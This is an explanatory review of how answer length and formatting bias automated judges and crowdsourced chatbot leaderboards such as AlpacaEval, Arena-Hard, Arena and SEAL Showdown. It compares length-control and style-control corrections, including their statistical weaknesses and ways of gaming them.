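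A chatbot's loss on the controlled leaderboard doesn't show that its tuning failed. Judging the tuning requires both raw and controlled win rates for the same model before and after it. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons of this kind for Llama 3 8B Instruct, tuned with DPO and several of its variants. After one pass through the training data, the DPO model had a raw win rate of 37.4% and a controlled one of 38.0%. After three passes, with adjusted settings, these rose to 43.9% and 43.7%, and its answers were 15% longer. The raw gain was 6.6 points and the controlled gain 5.7, so most of the improvement remained after controlling for length.

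Zhao and colleagues also tested a change to DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length, which removes an incentive to write more. In a comparison at three passes, the change shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate went from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. When Llama 3 70B judged the same models, the raw win rate rose by 1.0 point and the length-controlled one by 3.6. The improvement looks negligible on the raw metric, though the model trained with the change does about as well with shorter answers.

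A gain in raw win rate can also become a loss after controlling for length. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, a 2025 comparison of tuning methods for small models, most methods raised the raw win rate above the starting model's, but many lowered the length-controlled rate. The best raw win rate was about 36% and the best length-controlled rate about 17%, against an older and weaker baseline than GPT-4 Turbo.

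### Agreement with human votes

Low gameability alone doesn't make a metric good, since a metric that ignored the answers would have a gameability of zero. Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Across 38 chatbots, length control raised the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is plausible but misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

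The Arena rankings in this comparison were not adjusted for length. If voters and the judge had favoured length equally, removing the preference from only one ranking should have made the two less similar. The higher correlation suggests that length affected AlpacaEval more than it affected the votes. Developers may have contributed to this by tuning chatbots to do well on AlpacaEval.

A correlation of 0.98 also depends on including chatbots of widely varying strength, because almost any sensible test can tell a very strong chatbot from a very weak one. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena for 20 leading chatbots in April 2024. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) combined AlpacaEval's judging method with a newer judge, GPT-5.4-nano, and found a correlation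 of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.91) for 20 more recent chatbots that are closer in strength. That test used only 100 instructions, and other judges had similarly wide intervals, so it is weak evidence about which judge is best. It does show that a judge's ranking of close competitors is much less certain than the original 0.98 implies.

### Truncated answers and other corrections

A length correction can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that keeps GPT-4's answers only where they are much better than the baseline's and about equally long, and cuts all the others to a few characters. The truncated answers lose, so the raw win rate is 3.7%. But because the full-length answers win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

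The remedy is regularisation, a small penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what remains. This lowers the attacker's win rate to 12.2% and has almost no effect on ordinary chatbots. The attacker's rate is still more than three times its raw win rate, though the operators of a public leaderboard could easily spot hundreds of answers only a few characters long.

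Two simpler corrections came out of discussions among AlpacaEval's users. The length-balanced win rate is the equally weighted average of the chatbot's win rates on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and on those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
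|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Length balancing does badly against truncation because it gives its two groups equal weight, even when one is tiny. Suppose an attacker keeps 20 excellent answers, all slightly longer than the baseline's, and wins with 90% of them. The other 785 are truncated and win 1% of the time. The raw win rate is about 3%, but the average of the two groups' win rates is 45.5%.

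Length normalisation is harder to exploit by truncation than the regression and nearly as good on the other measures. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression mainly because its result can still be read as a win rate. With length normalisation, which divides by a function of length, the win rates of two opponents generally don't add up to 100%.

### Reward models as leaderboard judges

A reward model can replace the judge on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues ranked 184 chatbots with the eight reward models in which they had found a strong length bias. For each instruction, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between the chatbot's reward and the baseline's into a probability, then averaged the probabilities to get a win rate. They compared the rankings before and after length calibration. They also applied AlpacaEval's own regression to the rewards.

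The table shows gameability after each correction for four of the eight reward models:

| Reward model | Fixed penalty | AlpacaEval's regression | Length calibration | Penalty and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 13.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 25.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 12.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 20.2% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 37.8% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

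Length calibration was less gameable than AlpacaEval's regression for all eight reward models. The fixed penalty helped Eurus little or not at all, and it made InternLM2's ranking agree less with the reference rankings.

The last column helps explain a puzzle from the RewardBench results, where adding the penalty before calibration changed the scores even though the algorithm as written should cancel the penalty out. Here, combining the penalty with calibration raised InternLM2's gameability from 9.0% to 25.6%. Such a large change is hard to explain unless the penalty was added on top of the calibration and created a preference for short answers. Eurus's gameability didn't change, which fits this explanation because a fixed penalty has little effect on a model with large rewards.

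Huang and colleagues also give AlpacaEval's gameability in a figure as 11.05% without length control and 27.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues report 26% without length control and 10% with it, so the two labels in the caption are almost certainly swapped.

After calibration, the rankings agreed better with both the official AlpacaEval ranking and Chatbot Arena. The FsfairX ranking reached a correlation of 0.975 with AlpacaEval and 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena ranking. The agreement with AlpacaEval is weaker evidence, because the official ranking is itself length-controlled and removing the effect of length from another ranking would tend to bring the two together. The Arena comparison doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a calibrated open reward model can rank a broad range of chatbots about as well as GPT-4 can, at a lower cost.

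The two corrections use different evidence. AlpacaEval's regression estimates how verdicts on one chatbot vary with the length of its answers, which requires a record of which chatbot wrote each answer. Length calibration fits a single curve to about 150,000 answers from all the chatbots, so it reduces the stronger chatbots' lead if they also write longer answers. The high correlations with the Arena suggest that this did little damage among these 184 chatbots, but it could do more among a different group.

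### Arena-Hard and its style control

Arena-Hard, another automated leaderboard, uses harder questions than AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues built it from 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. A language model rated the prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled 500 from the topics with the highest ratings. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing the chatbot's answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, once in each order.

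Version 2.0 also has 250 creative-writing prompts. Its recommended setup uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control, which adds answer length and Markdown formatting to the regression that turns verdicts into scores. The Arena leaderboard makes a similar adjustment to human votes, and according to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has shown the adjusted results by default since May 2025.

Arena-Hard estimates the effect of style from the verdicts on all the chatbots whose results are stored on the user's computer. The corrected score of one chatbot therefore depends on which others are there. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward modelling, reports what happened when its researchers re-ran the official script without generating any new answers:

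| Chatbot | No style control | Style control, official leaderboard | Style control, local re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 |

Both style-controlled scores fell by 7.9 points, several times their margins of error, while the uncorrected scores stayed the same. The researchers therefore stopped using style control. But DeepSeek-R1 led by 14.5 points in both style-controlled versions, so the gap between the two chatbots was reproducible even though their scores were not. Comparing scores from different computers can therefore mislead. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by fixing the instruction difficulties and fitting each chatbot separately.

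### How the corrected scores hold up in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, and its official leaderboard ranks models by length-controlled win rate. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that figure alongside the raw win rate and a "discrete" win rate, which counts each comparison as a win or a loss. The choice of metric can affect how good a new method looks. In *AdaDPO* (2026), a variant of DPO beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of training settings on the length-controlled win rate, but in only 9 on the raw win rate.

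*AdaDPO* also treats a larger gap between the controlled and raw win rates as a sign that a model exploits length less. This reasonably describes the model's behaviour, but it isn't separate evidence of quality, because when the judge favours length, the gap grows whenever answers get shorter than the baseline's, whether they are good or bad.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) re-checked several AlpacaEval comparisons, both by using only instructions on which a chatbot's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and by fitting a simple regression for each chatbot. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher raw win rate than the larger Qwen3-235B but also wrote longer answers. It stayed ahead under both adjustments with all three judges, so length doesn't explain its lead.

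Qwen3-235B's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was less robust. All three judges put it ahead on raw win rate, but its answers averaged 2,577 characters to Claude's 1,471. After adjustment for length, the winner depended on the judge and on whether the adjustment used matching or regression. Matching by length discards many of the comparisons, while the regression has to predict results at lengths that Claude rarely writes.

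Neither method changes the judge's individual verdicts, which can vary between runs on the same answers. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on the same AlpacaEval answers, with its randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 5.3% of the verdicts. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the raw win rates, and every chatbot stayed on the same side of 50%. But in a ranking of ten chatbots, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to be statistically reliable, mainly because the sample had only 805 instructions.

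Arena-Hard can be less stable when two chatbots are closely matched. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Between runs, the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, although the overall score moved by about a point. With Arena-Hard's own scoring method, three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 chatbots. Correcting for length can't make differences of this size meaningful.

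Judges also have preferences unrelated to length. When Dubois and colleagues changed AlpacaEval's judge, five chatbots stayed in the same order but their win rates changed. Mistral Large gave its own answers a 45.5% win rate, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies also update or retire proprietary judges, so later researchers can't reproduce the old scores.

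Implausible wins by small models over GPT-4 can also survive length control. Zhao and colleagues' best version of Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 22.9% before tuning, and its answers averaged only 1,878 characters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a similarly small Llama model trained against a judge model came second on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with a style-controlled score of 90.8. Tuning can evidently raise a model's scores from automated judges in ways that have little to do with length or formatting.

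## Length and style control in crowdsourced votes

Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 chatbots from 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026).

Arena's style control estimates how much length and formatting sway these votes and removes that amount from the ratings.

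### From a vote to a rating

Visitors don't know which two chatbots they are comparing. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote, and only votes cast before then count. Arena also discards conversations in which visitors try to find out which model they are talking to. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

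The votes go into a logistic regression, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out in the August 2024 post that introduced style control:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but each β belongs to a chatbot rather than a single answer. Multiplying β by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to points on the Elo scale used in chess. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

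As with rewards, only differences between ratings matter, so the scale needs a fixed point. LMArena (2025) sets the rating of Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114. A chatbot's rank is one plus the number of chatbots ahead of it by more than the statistical uncertainty, so several chatbots can share a rank.

### Adding length and formatting to the regression

Style control adds four terms:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

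The z values measure how the two answers differ in token count and in their use of Markdown lists, headers and bold text. The γ coefficients measure how strongly each difference predicts votes. The adjusted ratings use only the β values, so they predict how people would vote if the two answers matched on all four features.

For each feature, z is a normalised version of

(A − B) / (A + B),

where A and B are the counts for the left and right answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

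AlpacaEval's regression instead divides the absolute difference by its standard deviation and applies tanh. If the standard deviation were 500 tokens, both of those pairs would get a value of 0.04. Answers of 2,000 and 1,000 tokens would get 0.96, while Arena's fraction is 0.33 for them, the same as for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Neither measure is clearly better. A reader may barely notice 20 extra tokens in a short reply, but 1,000 extra tokens may matter less in an essay than in an answer to a simple question.

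The fraction measures formatting more crudely than length. As published, it equals 1 whether an answer has one header or ten, as long as the other answer has none.

Arena also fits one length coefficient, γ, for all chatbots, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each. Because each chatbot has its own strength coefficient, β, its usual strength and usual length have little effect on γ. Arena estimates γ mainly from how votes between the same two chatbots change with the difference in length. If GPT-4o-mini beats Claude 3 Opus more often when its answer is longer than usual, γ goes up. Style control then applies this γ to the usual difference in length between the two chatbots. This assumes that extra length wins votes at the same rate whether a chatbot usually writes long answers or only occasionally does.

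### The first results, August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the three Markdown features only, and with length only. These are the coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

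The meaning of the 0.249 coefficient depends on its unit. The post normalizes the fraction but doesn't define "normalize". In a regression, normalizing usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and LMSYS could compare the sizes of the coefficients only if the features shared some such scale. If the post uses the usual definition, one unit is one standard deviation of the proportional difference in length.

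On that reading, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56% of the time, because σ(0.249) is 0.56. The advantage is 0.249 × 174, or about 43 rating points. If the standard deviation were 0.3, which is only a guess, an answer one unit longer would be 1.9 times as long as the other.

A chatbot that wins 60% of its votes against a rival leads by 70 rating points. If its answers are always one unit longer than the rival's and the formatting is the same, style control attributes 43 of those points to length. The remaining 27 points correspond to a predicted win rate of 54% at equal length.

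Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Formatting explains little of the preference for length, since adding Markdown to the regression lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

The effect on ranks was large for some chatbots:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
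|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length control alone accounts for nine of the twelve places that Grok-2-mini lost, but only two of the five that GPT-4o-mini lost. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from length control and eight from Markdown control, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A chatbot's adjustment for a feature depends on both the coefficient and how unusual its answers are in that respect. Opus's answers probably contained much less Markdown than those of other chatbots but were not much shorter.

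The Markdown-only ranks also include some of the effect of length, because lists partly act as a proxy for length when the regression omits it. The length-only ranks have less of this problem, since adding Markdown to the regression barely changes the length coefficient.

Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in rating. Five chatbots shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a small loss of points could let many rivals pass. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version, so the four features don't explain its lead.

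Controlling for length affected rankings differently on harder prompts. In Arena's Hard Prompts category, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th with length control alone. Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 12th with length control but only to 8th with Markdown control. With both controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

### Emoji and tone

By early 2025, chatbots on the leaderboard had started to write more cheerfully. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the regression. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone on a five-level scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

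The regression coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. The emoji coefficient was almost zero. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones, but these raw win rates don't take into account which chatbots wrote the answers.

The length coefficient was 0.238, close to the previous year's 0.249, so a preference for cheerful answers doesn't explain the preference for long ones.

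The tone labels may also reflect content. The post's example of a very negative answer is a blunt but correct reply to a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which would be odd if voters were reacting only to tone.

Controlling for style and tone together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard and raised Claude 3.7. Controlling for style alone had already lowered Grok-3, which ranked second without style control and fifth with it in an early April 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face. ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked second in both cases.

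### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena from the one it released. In an interview excerpted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a ranking without style control, based on votes from April to July 2025. In that ranking, the experimental Maverick was ninth, 57 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st and the released Maverick was 260th.

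The 99-place gap between the two rankings doesn't measure the effect of style, because the rankings differ in their dates, voters and opponents, and probably in whether they use style control. Zuckerberg's explanation doesn't separate length from tone or anything else Meta may have tuned. Style control would remove only the part of the gain that its four features capture.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Arena by researchers from Cohere Labs and several universities, Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Private tests let a developer compare several styles and publish the one voters like best.

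LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. The estimate covers only the gain from luck, which occurs because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. If voters prefer one variant for a real difference in style, such as longer answers, its advantage will remain as new votes arrive.

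LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements". This is true if "improvement" means anything that wins more votes, but a longer answer can win more votes without being more accurate.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers can still tune the released model to voters' tastes.

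### SEAL Showdown

A different group of users showed a similar preference on a second crowdsourced leaderboard. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the results, which come from a chat application run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The application occasionally asks users to compare their current chatbot's answer with another's. Of these users, 89% had at least some college education, and about 60% had voted three times or fewer.

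An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The figures don't add up to 100%, probably because users could also call a tie. They don't adjust for the strength of the chatbots, so they overstate the effect of length if stronger chatbots wrote the longer answers.

SEAL Showdown controls for the difference in tokens, the difference in Markdown elements and the difference in loading time. It uses plain differences, so 500 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. The regression also has a term for which chatbot the user was already talking to. The table shows how each control changed the ranks:

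| Chatbot | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from length control, which alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Before any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 Chat by more than the statistical uncertainty, but with all three controls it was 53 points behind. The Markdown control helped o3 most, because it often answered in plain text.

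The loading-time result is harder to interpret. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some chatbots load slowly because they reason before answering, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some of the credit these chatbots get for better answers. The control moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second to seventh place.

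### Style control on the 2026 leaderboard

Arena made style control its default in May 2025, but according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it set the web search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings on 26 August 2025 because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. A single set of style coefficients evidently doesn't suit every kind of prompt.

Arena has since controlled for other biases in the same way. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary conversations. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a chatbot had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

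Arena publishes the full history of its text leaderboard with and without style control, so anyone can calculate the current size of the adjustment. The dataset's announcement gives no figure, but the older coefficients allow a rough estimate. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable between April and July 2025. If the length coefficient is still about 0.24, one unit of extra length is worth about 41 points.

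On 22 November 2026, 41 points was more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on the leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Muse Spark 1.2 had 1,493. The top two chatbots were 7 points apart. If the length coefficient were a third too large, a chatbot whose answers were one unit longer than its rivals' would lose about 14 points too many, twice the gap between first and second place. Neighbouring ranks at the top can therefore depend on how accurately the regression estimates the effect of length.

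Anthropic's models ranked third, fifth, seventh and ninth in the default version of the French-language leaderboard on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) on 15 December 2025. Six days later, its best model ranked eighth in the version without style control. This difference matches the gains that Claude models made from style control in 2024, but it is weak evidence because many of the ratings had margins of error of more than 30 points and some votes arrived between the two dates.

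### Confounders and randomised trials

A regression on votes can mistake the effect of good content for an effect of length. Andy Liu (2026) shows how large this error can be when the regression omits the chatbots' identities. He used 11 features of the text, such as word count and the number of paragraphs, to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles. Given a random win and a random loss, his regression scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, and word count was the strongest predictor.

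Stronger chatbots may write longer answers, so Liu also looked at battles between chatbots whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and the regression's success rate fell to 58.5%. Much of the apparent effect of length probably came from the strength of the chatbots. Some of it may have moved to correlated features, since the number of paragraphs and bullet points became more important.

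Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when chatbots are evenly matched. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a success rate of 58.5%, since guessing would achieve 50%. He also measures a chatbot's strength by its overall win rate, which is a problem because that rate already includes any votes the chatbot won through style.

Arena's regression has a β for every chatbot, so it largely avoids confusing a chatbot's overall strength with the length of its answers. It can't separate length from quality among a single chatbot's answers. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and warns of unobserved confounders. It gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer includes an explanation of the steps. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, but the regression attributes the extra votes to length. The length coefficient is then too large, and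 style control lowers the scores of chatbots that write long answers by too much.

The length coefficient can also be too small. If a chatbot rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its longest answers are often its worst. The votes could then show only a weak relationship between length and winning, even if voters considerably favour the longer of two equally good answers. Chatbots that write long answers would then keep part of their undeserved advantage after the adjustment.

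In 2024, LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and Markdown to address unobserved confounders. The changelog records many changes since July 2025, including new terms for position and company, but no such trials. SEAL Showdown's measurements are also observational, and Scale AI warns of the same problem.

Researchers could write a longer version of a chatbot's answer with the same information, then randomly choose which version to show voters against the same rival answer. Because the choice is random, any difference in win rate would come from the added words. Randomly telling a chatbot to be brief or detailed would take less work, but it would change the information in the answer as well as its length. Neither trial would settle whether Arena should subtract the effect of length, because a voter who prefers a longer explanation may find it easier to understand.

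## When length carries useful content

All the length adjustments described so far rest on the assumption that a longer answer is no better for being longer. Huang and colleagues state this explicitly as the independence assumption of length calibration. Readers must also make it to treat adjusted scores from the AlpacaEval and Arena regressions as measures of quality. The assumption holds when the extra length is padding, but some answers are longer because they are more complete.

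*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of padding. A prompt asks whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words to one of about 200, but people preferred the shorter one.

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. A short answer factorises the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and declares the result proved. A longer answer adds that among three consecutive whole numbers at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their product is a multiple of 6. The proof is incomplete without that explanation, so a judge is right to prefer the longer answer.

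### Confounders and mediators

A confounder causes two things, so they occur together even if neither affects the other. If stronger chatbots write longer answers, longer answers will win more votes even if voters ignore length. The chatbots' strength is the confounder, and adjusting for it removes the false impression that length wins votes.

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If a developer trains a chatbot to explain more, its answers get longer, and a judge may then prefer them partly for their length. Length is the mediator here. The controlled direct effect is how much the judge's verdict changes when the chatbot replaces the baseline while length stays fixed.

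Dubois and colleagues call length both an "undesirable mediator" and a confounder in the same paper. They base their length-controlled win rate on methods for estimating a controlled direct effect, with the difference in length held at zero. Adjusting for a confounder improves the answer to the original question, but holding a mediator fixed answers a different one. Whether that is the right question depends on why the answers are longer.

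Estimating the controlled direct effect also requires that nothing outside the regression affects both length and the verdict. The missing step of the proof violates this condition because it is an unobserved confounder of the kind LMSYS warned about in the Arena votes.

Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts ask for simple facts and half for proofs. On every prompt, the judge's length bias adds 0.2 to the longer answer's log-odds of being preferred. On proofs, the longer answer also includes a step that the shorter one omits, which adds another 0.8. A regression with one length coefficient for all prompts would estimate it at about 0.6.

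| Prompt | Longer answer's raw win rate | After subtracting 0.6 | With only the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| Proof | 73% | 60% | 69% |

The adjustment overcorrects for length on both kinds of prompt. The proof prompts inflate the length coefficient, and the regression applies the same coefficient to the simple factual prompts.

A different kind of data might help, though more of the same kind wouldn't. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

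### Desirability and information

Hu and colleagues try to explain the preference for length by splitting an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which usually rises as text gets longer and more varied. They assume quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

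To test this, they gave GPT-4 Turbo different instructions on the AlpacaEval prompts and had the same model judge the results against its standard answers. In one experiment, they kept entropy roughly constant and varied desirability. Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Biased, illogical and abusive answers also lost, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more often than not. In a second experiment, they varied only how much detail they asked for, and the win rate rose with entropy.

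The repeated answers show that this judge doesn't reward length alone, though repetition is easier to spot than ordinary padding. The experiments don't establish that the two parts add up to quality, because Hu and colleagues never measure desirability separately. Entropy is also a poor measure of useful information, since adding a false or irrelevant detail can raise it as much as adding the missing step of a proof.

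A related test asked GPT-4 Turbo to keep its answers within set word limits:

| Word limit | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Entropy rose throughout, but the raw win rate fell in the last band, so beyond some point extra text hurt more than it helped. The length-controlled win rate fell much further, by 18 points. Nearly all of these answers must have been far longer than the baseline's, which average 364 words, so there was little data for the regression to estimate how they would do at equal length.

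### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues propose replacing the statistical adjustment with a direct comparison. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of answers in the table as baselines and compares each chatbot answer with the baseline answer from the same word band. They also recruited 25 people who work with language models to judge the same pairs. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo under three instructions, the last of which asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers:

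| Instruction | Judge, raw | People, raw | Length-controlled | Judge, matched length | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50 points with the automated judge and 51 with people, which suggests that the preference for longer answers isn't limited to automated judges. People may share the judge's bias, or the detailed answers may have been better.

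People's votes at matched length are a better target for the length-controlled win rate than their raw votes. Hu and colleagues criticise the win rate for being far from the raw votes, but this is unfair because people cast those votes on answers of different lengths, and the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of that difference. Across GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the average gap is 13.6 points from the raw votes and 8.3 from the votes at matched length.

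An 8-point error is still large, and the errors are worst for concise answers. Llama's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them only 7.2% of the time at matched length. The figures for Qwen were 31.0% and 8.6%. One likely reason is that both chatbots left out useful content when told to be brief, and the regression attributed the resulting losses to length.

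The two methods also control for length differently. Matching compares one brief answer with another. The regression uses only the difference in length, so it predicts the same result for two 100-word answers as for two 400-word answers. It would therefore miss the difference if a chatbot did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo when both had to be brief but almost as well when both had room to explain.

Matched comparison has its own weaknesses. The length bands are wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing an answer's length may change its quality. This seems to be true of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, whose longest answers did worse than its second-longest. A chatbot that pads its answers from 700 words to 900 would therefore probably be compared with weaker baseline answers. Even where the baseline is equally good at every length, padding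 does little to lower the chatbot's score because the baseline's answer is padded too. Choosing a suitable length is part of answering well, but neither matching nor regression rewards it much.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much of the gain from DPO remains when answer lengths are matched. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chatbot, before and after DPO. The tuning made its answers about 40% longer.

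| Model size | Raw gain | Gain at matched length | Share left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 68% | 53% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 79% | 56% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 84% | 67% |

The log-odds column gives the fairer comparison, because the models start from a higher win rate at matched length, and the same improvement adds more percentage points from there. Measured in log-odds, between half and two thirds of the gain didn't depend on longer answers.

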